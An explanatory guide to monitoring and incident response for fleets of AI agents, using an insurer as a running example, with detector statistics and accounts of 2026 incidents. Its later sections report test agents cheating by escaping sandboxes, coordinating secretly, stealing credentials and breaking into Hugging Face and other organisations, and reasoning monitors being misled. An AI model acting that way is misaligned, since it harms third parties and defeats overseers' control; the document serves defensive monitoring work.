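4. **Logs.** Each firm keeps a signed record of the messages it sends and receives. If a claim is disputed or either firm suspects an attack, both provide the relevant records within one working day. A named arbitrator decides disputes that the firms cannot settle.
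5. **Disconnection.** Either firm can disconnect immediately without giving a reason. Employees then handle open claims by telephone, and disconnecting does not cancel repairs that the insurer has already accepted.

The agreement also needs to limit what the garage may do with customers' details, including whether it may pass them to its own suppliers' agents. The insurer cannot recall the data once it has sent it. The firms should decide in advance who will tell customers about a leak and who will investigate.

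Software should enforce as many of these terms as possible. The insurer's harness can reject unsigned messages, unknown forms and prices above the limit without using a model to interpret the contract. But it cannot detect a signed completion notice that is false, such as one sent before the car is repaired.

Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, propose a way for agents to make such agreements automatically. In their ten-step procedure, agents find each other in a directory, check credentials and sign a statement of the service and its terms before work begins. The paper supports the procedure with a security analysis and a worked example of translating a document, neither of which shows that it works in ordinary business. Two firms that already know each other can skip the directory, but a signed, machine-readable version of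 their terms would be useful.

Before the agents go live, the firms should test them together with invented claims. The tests should include a stolen key, a corrected invoice that arrives just before payment, a hidden instruction in an estimate and a sudden disconnection. If the repair firm will not take part, the insurer can build a stand-in for the repair firm's agent and test against that. The insurer will learn less this way because the real agent may behave differently, so it should start with a much lower payment limit and have an employee confirm every price.

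## Anomaly monitoring across a fleet of customer service agents

Under their agreement, the insurer and the repair firm each keep a log of their own agent's messages. Some problems will be visible only when someone combines the two logs, because each log looks normal on its own. The same can happen inside one company if separate teams watch separate agents.

### The 45-agent scenario

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) illustrate this in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* with a hypothetical fleet of 45 customer service agents. The scenario comes from a catalogue of threats that they drafted with the help of generative AI.

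Fifteen agents give general support, fifteen solve technical problems and fifteen manage accounts. Each group has its own monitoring team, which compares current figures with a *baseline*, a record of normal behaviour. The teams express each difference as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations from the baseline average, and investigate anything above 2. One week, general support passes 13% of its contacts to the technical agents, up from the usual 12% (a z-score of 1.1). The technical agents refer 19% of theirs to senior specialists, up from 18% (1.3). The account agents' figures are ordinary, so all three teams report a normal week.

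In the pooled records, 18% of the week's 45,000 contacts were passed in a loop between agents. A typical customer had lost service because of a billing error. General support sent the customer to a technical agent, which passed the case to an account agent. The account agent returned it because the service had to be restored first. These cases took 23 minutes on average instead of seven, and the pooled z-score was 4.2.

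The invented numbers are slightly inconsistent, since general support passes on only 13% of its contacts but 18% of all contacts supposedly circle by that route. The pattern is also waste rather than an attack. Still, it is realistic that each team counted its own handoffs and nobody followed a customer from one team to the next. In a security version of the scenario, 20 accounts attack agents across the fleet. Each agent records too few violations to stand out, so the campaign is visible only in a count by account.

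*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports experiments in which checks that saw only one agent's information failed once the protected data was spread across several agents. A reviewer that could see all the agents' information blocked the forbidden actions and still allowed the matching legitimate ones, but only when it could trace where each piece of data had come from. When the data was spread as widely as possible, 19 of 168 cases could not be traced. Pooling agents' records is therefore useful only if the records can be linked.

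### What to record for each action

Here is a record of the £1,640 payment to Hillside Garage from the earlier approval example:

| Field | Entry for this payment | What an investigator can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The claims handler who started the task | Actions that nobody requested |
| Agent | Claims agent, copy 7 | Other actions by the same copy |
| Versions | Model, harness, payment tool and approval policy | Behaviour that changed after an update |
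| Input sources | Two quotes and the garage's message of 14:02, each with a hash | Every claim that the same document affected |
| Call and arguments | Pay £1,640 to Hillside Garage for claim 4471 | A changed amount or payee |
| Data volume | One customer record read, 2 KB sent | Bulk copying |
| Destination | The payment company's address | Data sent somewhere new |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and the exact text they saw | Approvals that covered something else |
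| Result | The payment company's receipt number | Payments that failed or happened twice |

The insurer should record blocked calls as well as completed ones. To judge an action, the operator needs a record of who authorised it and, where available, a receipt from the service that carried it out. The receipt matters because an agent can report success when it has failed, and because many monitoring dashboards show only whether an agent is running. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, points out that a regular "heartbeat" signal shows only that the agent has reported recently.

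### Joining records from several providers

The insurer's harness should create a random *trace identifier* when a customer makes contact and attach it to every model request, tool call and handoff that follows. One search can then retrieve the whole chain. The identifier should contain no personal details, because suppliers will store it. If the repair firm's agent sends its own identifier, the harness should record it but not use it in place of the insurer's, since an outsider could copy an identifier from another claim.

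A common format makes the records easier to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, describes each timed step as a *span* and links it to the step that started it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls and agent operations, and that proposals would extend them to tasks and tool calls. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a platform that also records a span for every memory access and message. The insurer would need those spans to investigate memory poisoning. According to *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), connecting six agent frameworks to three monitoring tools takes 18 integrations without a shared format and nine with one.

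Some suppliers will drop the insurer's identifier. Most assign their own request number, so the harness should store that number beside the trace identifier. Without either identifier, the insurer has to match records by time, account and amount, which is unreliable. In another constructed example from Nguyen and colleagues, one server's clock is three seconds fast and another's is two seconds slow, so simultaneous events appear five seconds apart, and logs arrive up to 30 seconds late. The links between spans are therefore a more reliable guide to the order of events than the timestamps.

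When suppliers *sample* their logs independently, few actions keep a complete record. Suppose an action produces one log entry at each of three suppliers, and each supplier keeps a random 10% of its entries. The chance that all three entries survive is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the suppliers instead choose entries by trace identifier, they keep the same 10% of actions, each with all its entries. For payments, bulk reads and permission changes, the contract should require suppliers to keep every entry.

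If a supplier offers no logs, the insurer can at least record what its agents send. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the company Gusto routes MCP traffic through its own proxy, which inspects prompts and guards tools. Such a proxy would have missed the blind copies that postmark-mcp added, so the insurer also needs the email provider's log. The insurer should extend the gateway's check against providers' usage records to every supplier and run it daily. Calls missing from a supplier's log may mean logging has broken.

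### Retention and privacy

The Drift intrusion began in March 2025, but the thefts from Salesforce came in August. A supplier that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost those from the start of the intrusion by then. Different retention periods also leave gaps when records are combined. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical company investigating 10,000 hiring decisions made by 20 agents. Because old records have expired and formats differ, the company recovers 8,200 decisions and can compare the reasons for only 4,800.

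Keeping all the data collected for monitoring creates another store of customers' messages, bank details and medical notes that a thief could copy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that checks agents and keeps only identifiers and totals in its routine measurements. The system samples the content needed for debugging, removes or reduces sensitive details, restricts access and deletes the content after a fixed period.

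Leaving content out entirely would make attacks much harder to detect. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on recorded sessions and measured how often they ranked a random attack above a random harmless session, where guessing gives 50%. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 64%. The same type of detector scored 92% when given the text of the calls and replies.

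The insurer can run its detectors as the text passes through, then store the score and a hash. It might keep the full text for 30 days, or longer if a claim is under investigation, and keep the other fields for 13 months. Staff who watch dashboards don't need to read customers' messages, and the log should record everyone who reads them.

### Kinds of detector

*Fixed rules* flag predefined events, such as an agent trying to add a garage to the payment list. They are easy to understand and need little computing power, but broad rules produce many false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several detection methods in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules that examined one event at a time found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When analysts could handle only 100 false alarms a day, the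 same rules found 1% of attacks.

*Statistical baselines* flag unusual amounts. If a customer service agent normally reads four records per contact with a standard deviation of one, a contact in which it reads nine has a z-score of 5. Boston and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 2 for most measures and 3 for timings, which are more often extreme. They flag only harmful deviations, such as unusually low accuracy or unusually high cost. They compare each run with the average of the other runs, because including the run itself would make its deviation look smaller.

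A baseline is of little use while the system is faulty. In 220 test runs of an early-stage audit agent, Boston and colleagues could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the parts fitted together affected both. Their severity rules still reduced the workload by sending 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and only 243 to people. The insurer should fix such defects before relying on small deviations from the baseline.

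*Sequence and graph detectors* examine how actions connect. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal structure of an agent's work from past runs and checks new runs against it. For the insurer, a payment without an earlier policy lookup would stand out even if the amount was ordinary. Graphs can also link people, devices and services that appear in the same events. In Canale's simulation, passing suspicion along these links raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, at the same limit of ten false alarms a day. Zavrak found little benefit from graphs, but those graphs covered single sessions, where there is less to connect.

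In *language-model triage*, a model reads each alert with its supporting records and decides whether a person needs to see it. In Canale's tests, a model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given but dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks. The safer design used fixed rules to send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when its confidence was very high. The complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The insurer could have a model summarise and rank every alert, but should not let it close any alert about a payment or a bulk read.

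A small conventional classifier can sometimes detect failures better than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best language-model judge found 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. If a task produces a receipt, checking it is simpler than using either method.

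*Decoy credentials* are fake keys or accounts that no legitimate task uses. The insurer could put a false database token in the gateway's settings and a fictitious policyholder in the customer database, then raise an alert whenever anyone uses the token or opens the record. A thief who copied the gateway's keys might try the false one, and so might an agent that goes beyond its task, like the one at PocketOS that used a powerful token it had found on a developer's machine. Decoys can't detect an attacker who never touches them. False alarms should be rare, though backups and routine scans may touch a decoy and need an exception.

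### Measured rates and live systems

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and they depend as much on the data as on the method. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared three kinds of detector on the same 75 scenarios of computer activity. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study that applied general monitoring rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, the test suite used for CaMeL. gu-log (2026) lists the data behind the error rates given earlier for Anthropic's action classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of the same classifier.

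| Detector | Data | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier that reads tool-call text (Zavrak) | Sessions from 80 tasks using 34 tools | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| The same type of classifier (Zavrak) | 999 varied sessions using 2,084 tools | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| General monitoring rules (*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*) | Recorded AgentDojo runs | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Security rules (*From Noise to Signal*) | 51 anomalous and 24 normal scenarios | 16 of 51 | 1 of 24 |
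| Statistical detector (*From Noise to Signal*) | The same scenarios | 13 of 51 | 0 of 24 |
| Best language model (*From Noise to Signal*) | The same scenarios | 45 of 51 | 2 of 24 |
| Anthropic's classifier (gu-log) | 52 real cases of overstepping and 10,000 real tool calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's classifier (BestHub) | 253 actions in 128 invented server-maintenance scenarios | 19% | 19.8% |

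The last two rows show how poorly a rate from one test can predict the rate on another. The independent test deliberately varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage an action could do, so it was different and probably harder. Another Claude model labelled most of the results, with some human checking. Even so, a deployer whose agents do that kind of work would have been wrong to expect the published 83%.

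The way researchers divide their data can also inflate a score. Without message text, Zavrak's detector scored 90% when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 64% when the test tasks were new. It had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. Similarly, Canale's complete system found only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune it. On a set of real login records, Canale's detectors found the test attackers' activity within the ten-alarm limit only once.

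Live trials have a different problem, because real attacks may be too rare to measure. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran for 12 days in a working agent system without raising an alert. It therefore raised no false alarms, but the trial could not show whether its alerts would be right. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

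The insurer therefore has to measure its own detection and false-alarm rates. It can estimate the first by planting invented attacks and the second by having staff label a random sample of ordinary calls. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 harmless calls would give about 50 false alarms to study. The share of calls that a detector blocks can't replace these measurements because, as *Persona Guardrail* explains, a block rate becomes an error rate only when someone has established which blocks were right.

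### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the insurer runs a fleet of 45 customer service agents that make 200,000 tool calls a day, and ten of those calls are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious calls and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten malicious calls but also raises about 1,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts takes 84 hours.

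A better detector alone is unlikely to fix this. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or nine harmless calls flagged a day.

The insurer can instead require confirmation from a second detector before alerting anyone. Suppose this detector also catches 90% of attacks but has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten times the first detector's. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second confirms 90% of the nine true alerts and 5% of the 1,000 false ones.

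| Rule for alerting a person | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both detectors, with independent errors | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Both detectors, if the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |

In the middle row, checking takes about five hours a day, which one person can do, but the insurer misses two of the ten attacks instead of one. The last row shows what happens if the detectors share a weakness, for example because both are models that react to unusual but harmless documents. A better pair would be a model that reads the garage's message and a rule that compares the payee with the claim record.

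Some events should trigger a response without a second signal, such as the use of a decoy credential or an attempt to export the whole customer database.

Zavrak's 7.1% false-alarm rate applies to whole sessions, not calls. The fleet in the 45-agent scenario handles about 6,400 contacts a day, so that rate would produce about 450 false alerts a day if each contact is one session. Canale combines all alerts about one person, device or service within 24 hours, so an analyst opens one file instead of twenty. Even so, when the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within the same alarm limit halved. The insurer should check its alert numbers before adding agents.

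### Automatic cut-offs

At Cloudflare, the thief copied the text of the support cases in a little over three minutes. Even a correct alert would have reached a person too late, so some limits have to stop an agent automatically. (The section on OpenAI and Hugging Face describes how people handled alerts in a real incident, and the one on the CoSAI framework covers who should act on them.)

If the fleet's 6,400 daily contacts arrive over ten hours, each agent handles about 14 an hour. The insurer might start with these limits:

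| Measure | Limit | Automatic action | Legitimate work it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Twice an agent's busiest five minutes in the past 90 days, for one tool | Pause that agent's use of that tool | Calls during a storm, when many customers claim at once |
| Spending | £20,000 a day in payments that nobody has approved individually | Require approval for every further payment | Genuine repairs late on a busy day |
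| Data volume | 40 customers' records an hour for one agent, or 1,300 for the fleet | Cancel the agent's database token, or all the agents' tokens | A recall that affects many policyholders |

The system that holds the money or data should enforce the limit, since anyone who steals a token can bypass the agent's harness. For limits on data volume, that system is the insurer's own database.

Monitoring needs to track the fleet's total as well as each agent's activity, because individual limits add up. A limit of 40 records an hour for each of 45 agents would allow 1,800 an hour across the fleet, almost three times the normal number. Fernandez, whose history-based control for financial requests appeared in the section on CaMeL, found the same effect in a test with several agents. Each agent could take two actions before the system intervened, so the total grew with the number of agents and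 would reach 90 for a fleet of 45.

Limits that are too broad cause a different problem. An earlier version of Fernandez's system counted all of an agent's requests together, so an agent that did a lot of harmless work in one area could have an unrelated, high-value request refused. The newer version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. In the insurer's case, an agent that has answered hundreds of questions about opening hours could still make its first payment of the day.

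A cut-off should stop as little as possible. Pausing one agent for 15 minutes delays about four customers, while pausing the whole fleet delays about 160. The response can also be milder than a full stop. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

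Before switching on a limit, the insurer should apply it to the past year's records and count how often it would have triggered. A limit that would have stopped the fleet on the day of every large storm would fail customers when they most need help. Staff could raise the limit for a few hours during a storm, but the increase should expire automatically. Fernandez tracks how often requests reach a control's boundary, because a control that never triggers gives no evidence that it works. A monthly test with invented records would show whether the database cancels the token.

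### When a provider updates a model

A model update can make every agent look suspicious at once. Suppose each agent's daily average is four record lookups per contact, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A new model version checks each policy twice, and the average rises to five. Every agent now has a z-score of 2.5, and the monitoring team gets 45 alerts for a harmless change. If the team then switches off the detector, it may miss a real theft that week.

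The insurer should keep a separate baseline for each model version. When it controls the timing of an update, it can give the new version to three agents first and compare them with the other 42 during the same hours, so that a busy day does not look like an effect of the update. The new baseline should include only records that someone has reviewed, because if the detector learned from an attack during the changeover, later attacks of that kind would look normal.

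During the changeover, the old and new detector settings can run side by side, with only the old ones raising alerts. *Persona Guardrail* uses disagreements between an active policy and a trial one to find examples worth investigating. Staff can start with these examples instead of reviewing every call.

Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. To detect this, the insurer can run the same 50 invented contacts through its agents every morning and compare the number of calls, the tools used and the results from day to day. A sudden difference on identical inputs suggests that a model or tool has changed, rather than the mix of customers.

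Comparing agents is useful just after an update, because an agent that differs from others on the same version is still unusual. These comparisons cannot reveal a problem that affects all the agents, such as a new version that follows planted instructions more readily. The insurer should therefore repeat its planted attacks on each new version and keep the automatic cut-offs in place throughout. If lookups triple on the day of an update, the database limit will stop the agents whether the new model or a thief caused the increase.

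## Detection and response across companies: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had monitoring and received alerts. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took another week to realise the agents were its own.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, they tried to cheat by finding the solutions elsewhere. They used exposed credentials and software flaws to escape the test environment, enter Hugging Face's production systems and spread through them. Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages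 through an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack.

### A test with the safeguards removed

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. A research prototype carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model also running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

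In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions from its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside the test by more than 99%, and that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results may overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. Still, the insurer's claims agent, which uses a commercial model with its usual safeguards, is far less likely to break into another company than the agents in the test were.

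Ordinary agents are also given some impossible tasks, which is one condition that led these agents astray. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The insurer's agent will also get tasks it cannot finish, such as a claim with no valid policy number. It needs an easy way to pass them to a person, and staff should check any agent that keeps trying after repeated failures.

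The response to the alerts is also relevant to any deployer, because it depended on people and procedures rather than on the missing safeguards.

### The two timelines

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it | |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and responders find an administrator-level compromise | |
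| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs | |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices that the agents are attacking Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion, with the attacker still unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to start shutting down the tests | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials that its agents had taken | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
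| 21 July | Discloses its role | |

It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last agent action Hugging Face recovered was on Monday 13 July, so the newspaper's account would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

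The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline are roughly the time between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI says it found the connection only on 20 July, so the delay does not mean that it knew and kept quiet.

### How stolen credentials joined the investigations

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), an earlier timeline based on a talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.) Hugging Face had already publicly described the attacker as an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research, that worked from many short-lived sandboxes. In hindsight this sounds a lot like OpenAI's tests, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have made the connection.

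The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, responders examined files that agents had stored in an outside account and found credentials for Hugging Face. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

The match alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had started with publicly exposed credentials that an unrelated attacker could also have found. But Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

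Comparing such evidence on 17 July might have revealed the link three days earlier, depending on when Hugging Face found the server name. When a supplier is breached, the insurer should therefore do more than ask whether its own data is safe. It can send the supplier a list of its server names, internet addresses and service accounts, and ask whether any appear in the supplier's logs. The two companies can compare long random tokens by exchanging hashes, so neither has to send a working credential.

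OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. OpenAI's later technical report names Modal, a hosting company where the agents took over a customer's application and used it as a base. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI does not name the company whose storage account the agents used, and found no sign of damage there beyond that account. OpenAI also told JFrog about the flaws in the JFrog package server that OpenAI used to supply software to the agents.

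Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside base while stopping the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct what had happened. The insurer could ask a hosting company to preserve such logs, but should not enter somebody else's machine to get them without legal advice.

### Where OpenAI lost time

The first delay came from the decision not to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By then agents had had administrator access to the package server for a day, which OpenAI did not discover until 5 July.

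Stopping the run would have given staff time to inspect the server while the agents were idle, but it might not have prevented the later intrusion, since OpenAI could have restarted the run with other flaws still in place. OpenAI now lets paged responders end an experiment. It is also building tools to stop every run of a given type across the company, so its responders in June may have lacked a quick way to do this.

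Meanwhile, nobody in a position to act had all the information. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The responders on 27 June also saw the board. But the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July did not know that the board existed or understand its significance. They had evidence of a compromised server, but no evidence that agents had been sharing ways around their restrictions for six weeks.

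OpenAI was also slow to treat the agents' behaviour as an incident, opening a formal security incident only after the package server had gone down. It then responded as it might to any software flaw. Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server, blocked the known attack routes and told the vendor. These steps were sensible, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks, and the package server still had unknown flaws. Tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

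OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to define triggers for escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who can pause the work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. (The section on the CoSAI framework covers how to put such decisions into a response plan.)

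Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period 7–13 July. Their brief therefore excluded the advice on 27 June and the response on 19 July.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and tests of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

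On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for keys and passwords, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If OpenAI had paused the tests half an hour after the alert, it would have stopped them about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But an alert reached staff two weeks before the intrusion, and they found an explanation for it and let the test continue. The new rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June only if the responders had understood that an alert can be correct even when its cause is known. The scanning did happen, and the agents did try to get around their restrictions.

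The insurer could adopt the rule and clarify that staff may let the agent continue only if they can show that the reported action did not happen or that somebody authorised it. Suppose the claims agent tries to use an unfamiliar database account, and the engineer on duty finds that the agent was stuck on a claim with a missing record. That explains the attempt but does not show that anybody authorised it, so the agent should stay paused.

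This will cause some unnecessary pauses. In the earlier example of a fleet with two independent detectors, staff received about 50 false alerts a day. If one in ten took more than 30 minutes to clear, and each of those paused one agent for an hour, about 70 of the fleet's 6,400 daily contacts would be delayed, which seems acceptable.

### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

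Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

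Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the intrusion more fully. As quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test and its solutions. The agents also read some operational records of customers' searches. On 16 July, the company could say only that it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

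Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model that they can run themselves. It does not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models for security work. A deployer can apply for such access in advance, but it would still have to send another company its logs, which may contain working passwords.

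If the insurer doesn't own hardware that can run a large model, it could rent suitable machines in an account separate from its production systems, or hire a response firm that already has them. It should not depend on its gateway for this work, since the attacker may have compromised it. Once a year, staff can give the chosen model the log of an old or simulated attack and check whether it completes the analysis.

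An attacker's log may also contain injected instructions, so the model should work from read-only copies, with no internet access and no power to change anything. A person should check the model's main findings against the original records before the insurer tells a customer that their data is safe.

### Anthropic's search of its past tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff found runs that might have reached the internet and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In the most serious incident, which involved four runs of one test, Claude models took credentials and gained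 access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic did not notice any of them at the time, and neither did the two victims it had contacted by 30 July. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had left them connected to the internet.

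Anthropic notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it found the credentials. A delay of a few days matters even when an intrusion is months old, because stolen credentials can still work. The insurer should therefore send victims a short warning at once and the details later.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. It had covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but this was also possible in some of the other runs. In September, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A deployer looking for past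 intrusions should likewise start with evidence of what its agents contacted rather than a list of systems that were supposed to be offline.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept saying that their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. An incident report written on the first day can state what an agent did, but it should treat the agent's own explanation as unconfirmed.

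Automated monitoring has this problem too. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be safer if an unexpected network connection could also trigger it, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

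Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but not every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

### A testing supplier shared by several laboratories

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one supplier, which Anthropic's July report identifies as Irregular for the first three. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the site's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for tests. Anthropic's account supports this for its own four incidents but does not cover the other laboratories. A shared supplier also does not explain the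 Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI ran that test on its own infrastructure.

If several laboratories did use faulty environments from the same supplier, each could have treated its first incident as an isolated mistake. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It also says both companies should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began.

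The insurer should do the same when it hires a firm to test its claims agent. Before any agent runs in the test environment, the insurer can try to reach an outside server from inside it. The contract should also require the firm to tell the insurer if another customer has an incident in a similar environment. The firm can describe the fault without naming that customer.

### CERT-In's notice on AI agents

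India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described other intrusions by AI agents in an advisory dated 15 October, on its *Advisories* page. The advisory covers several disclosures from AI model providers whose agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions, and all of them learned of them because the providers came forward.

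The advisory also covers criminals who deliberately used open-source agents to attack Indian organisations. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) stresses that both kinds of agent exploited old, well-known security gaps. In the disclosed cases, these included credentials left in public code, and cloud accounts with too many permissions. Agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so removing one intruder did not help while the credential still worked.

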